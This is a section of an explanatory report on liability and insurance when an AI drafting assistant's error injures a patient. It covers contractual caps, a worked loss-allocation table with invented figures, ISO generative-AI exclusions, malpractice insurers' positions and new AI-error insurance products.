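Suppose a clinic pays a product builder $50,000 a year for a drafting assistant, and the contract caps the builder's liability at one year's fees. The assistant proposes a dangerous dose, a doctor signs the order, and a court holds the clinic liable to the patient for $2 million. The clinic then proves that the builder broke the contract. This example uses invented figures and leaves out legal costs, deductibles and later premium increases.

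| Situation | Clinic pays | Insurer pays | Builder pays | Patient goes without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic has insurance for the full loss | $0 | $1,950,000 | $50,000 | $0 |
| Clinic's insurance stops at $1 million | $950,000 | $1,000,000 | $50,000 | $0 |
| No insurance, but the clinic can afford to pay | $1,950,000 | $0 | $50,000 | $0 |
| No insurance, and the clinic has only $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 | $50,000 | $1,450,000 |
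| As above, but the court also holds the builder liable to the patient for the full loss | $500,000 | $0 | $1,500,000 | $0 |

In the first row, the insurer pays the patient $2 million, takes over the clinic's claim against the builder and collects the $50,000. The second row is realistic for the United States, where many doctors are insured for up to $1 million per claim.

The builder pays 2.5% of the loss in each of the first four rows, but it might pay nothing. Such contracts often exclude indirect losses, and the builder could argue that money the clinic owes a patient is an indirect loss. If the builder pays a model developer $8,000 a year on similar terms, it can recover at most $8,000 of the $50,000 it owes the clinic.

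The last row differs because the cap binds only the clinic, which agreed to it. The patient can still sue the builder for her full loss if she can prove negligence or a defect, and in the EU a manufacturer cannot use a contract to limit what it owes an injured person. Suing the builder is worthwhile mainly when the clinic cannot pay.

A builder has a reasonable argument for the cap. If each clinic had a 1% chance per year of such a loss, covering it in full would cost the builder an average of $20,000 per clinic, or 40% of the fee. A single fault that injured one patient at each of 50 clinics would cost $100 million, while those clinics pay the builder a total of $2.5 million a year. But a builder that risks only $50,000 has less reason to find the fault, unless it expects patients to sue it directly.

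### Exclusions for generative AI

The fourth row could also describe an insured clinic whose policy excludes AI. Until recently, most business insurance policies did not mention AI, and insurers paid for losses involving it because the wording did not exclude them. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, explains that insurers never priced this risk and worry that one fault could produce thousands of identical claims at once.

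Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard exclusions written by ISO, a subsidiary of the data company Verisk that drafts the wording many of them use. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three forms:

- CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation
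- CG 40 48 removes only the personal and advertising injury cover
- CG 35 08 removes cover for bodily injury and property damage from a separate policy for products and finished work

All three apply to harm "arising out of" generative AI. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the insurance agents' trade association Big "I", gives the definition, which includes any machine-learning system "trained on data with the ability to create content or responses".

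These ISO forms change general liability policies, which cover accidents such as a visitor slipping on a wet floor. Doctors and lawyers normally insure their professional mistakes under a different policy, so the forms would seldom determine whether an insurer pays for a wrong drug order. They are more likely to leave a shop without coverage if its chatbot tells a customer to mix two cleaning products.

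The insurer W.R. Berkley has written a much broader exclusion for other policies, including errors and omissions insurance, which covers professional mistakes. It applies to AI use "by any person or entity", and even to a policyholder's failure to notice that someone else's material came from AI. The solicitor in the Qatar National Bank case, who relied on research his client had done with AI tools, could have lost his cover under such wording. Any compensation for his client would then have depended on whether the solicitor or his firm could pay out of their own money.

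Insurers have permission to use the exclusions in most of the country, but it is unclear how often they do. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that the insurance seller Trades Coverage found 4,078 records of generative AI exclusions in state filings up to 31 July, with 2,369 already in force. A filing lets an insurer use a form in a state, so one insurer can account for dozens of records without adding the exclusion to any policy. A later article, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026), describes filings as policies in its headline and names Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway, AIG and Berkley among the companies that had filed by April.

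*Is the market headed towards a second silent cyber problem with AI?* (Insurance Insider, 2026) reports that people in the market did not often see American insurers using the exclusions. Insurers were competing hard for customers, and removing cover makes it harder to win them. The London market had not produced equivalent forms by June. In July, Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the ISO forms, did not know how many insurers were adopting them. The co-founder of Testudo had predicted that 95% of insurers would use them immediately, but his start-up sells replacement cover, so he stood to gain if they did.

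When insurers do use AI exclusions, they and their customers will probably argue about what "arising out of" means. A builder who used AI for one estimate on an otherwise ordinary job might find that a later injury claim is excluded. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned of "real confusion and uncertainty" if exclusions are too broad (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). One British underwriter told Insurance Insider that the American forms do not deal properly with AI agents. But most current agents run on language models that write text and code, so an insurer could reasonably argue that the ISO definition covers them.

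### Malpractice insurers and policies for AI errors

Malpractice insurers have been more reassuring. Deepika Srivastava, chief operating officer of The Doctors Company, a large American malpractice insurer, told Medical Economics (2025) that it had no exclusion for AI and would "still defend and potentially indemnify a physician" if AI played a part in a claim. "Potentially" leaves the company some room to refuse payment, though insurers always reserve the right to examine a claim before paying. In *How Is AI Changing Malpractice Insurance and Risk?* (February 2026), the company says it continues to support and defend doctors as new technologies arrive.

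The doctor in the cefepime case would therefore probably be covered, because signing an order without checking it is an ordinary medical mistake. Her cover would be less certain if her insurer had changed its policies. Srivastava said that some insurers were adding special terms for practices that rely heavily on AI, and that these terms may distinguish between FDA-approved and experimental tools. A hospital whose assistant avoided FDA review should ask how its insurer would classify the tool.

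A few companies sell insurance specifically for AI errors:

| Seller | What it offers | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re (aiSure) | Cover for inaccurate AI systems | Businesses that want a separate AI policy |
| HSB, part of Munich Re | Bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury that general policies may exclude | Small and medium-sized businesses, through partner insurers |
| Testudo | Injury, and other people's financial losses, from AI output | Companies that use other firms' AI, but not those that build or customise it |
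| CFC | Explicit AI wording in seven existing types of policy, including professional liability | Its existing kinds of customer |

Testudo's policy best fits the parties in this report's examples because it was designed to cover both a patient's injury and a bank customer's loss. The builder of the drafting assistant could not buy it and would have to rely on ordinary technology insurance. HSB announced its product in March 2026, and Coverager's *HSB introduces AI liability insurance for small businesses* reports that the product needed regulators' approval first.

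Risk & Insurance's *Worried About AI Risk?* calls the market for insurance that explicitly covers AI "early and thin". One industry executive expects separate AI policies to bring in $1 billion in premiums by 2029, compared with more than $15 billion now for cyber insurance, according to Insurance Insider.

Risk & Insurance's *AI Risk Is Here* describes a team of research scientists at Munich Re who look for ways to quantify AI risks. If builders had to let such a team test their products to get a good price on insurance for inaccuracy, hospitals might learn something about error rates that they cannot easily measure themselves.

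### What professionals and insurers expect

Doctors were worried about insurance before most of them used AI tools. Covington's *AI Brings New Insurance Concerns for Healthcare Providers* (2023) describes an American Medical Association survey in which doctors' main concern was whether malpractice insurance would cover AI. Most were still using AI tools or planning to use them soon. The survey is at least three years old, and a question about insurance doesn't show whether doctors thought they ought to be liable. The association also campaigns to limit doctors' liability, which gives it a reason to publicise the result.

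More recent surveys come from companies that sell or arrange insurance. The broker Gallagher found in 2026 that one in five insurance professionals had customers with losses linked to AI, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026). The share of customers with losses could be much lower, because each professional may have hundreds of customers. The insurer Beazley surveyed digital health executives, and *Digital health AI adoption is outpacing the policies covering it* (Rosanes, 2026) reports a gap between what they fear and what leads to claims.

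Gallagher also found that AI-related lawsuits rose by 137% between 2024 and 2025. Insurance Journal reports that patent claims made up 11.9% of the cases, copyright claims 11.2% and "personal injury" claims 10.2%. Unlike the cefepime case, these "personal injury" claims are disputes over privacy, personal data and "digital dignity". Insurers would therefore need better figures to justify excluding injuries from wrong medical advice because of the rise in lawsuits.

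Lawyers and financial firms were not asked in any of these surveys whom they expect to pay. Court rules and financial licences already make the lawyer or the firm the first to answer for harm, so those professions have more reason to ask whether their insurer will reimburse them than who answers first. A law firm can find out by reading its errors and omissions policy before the next renewal.
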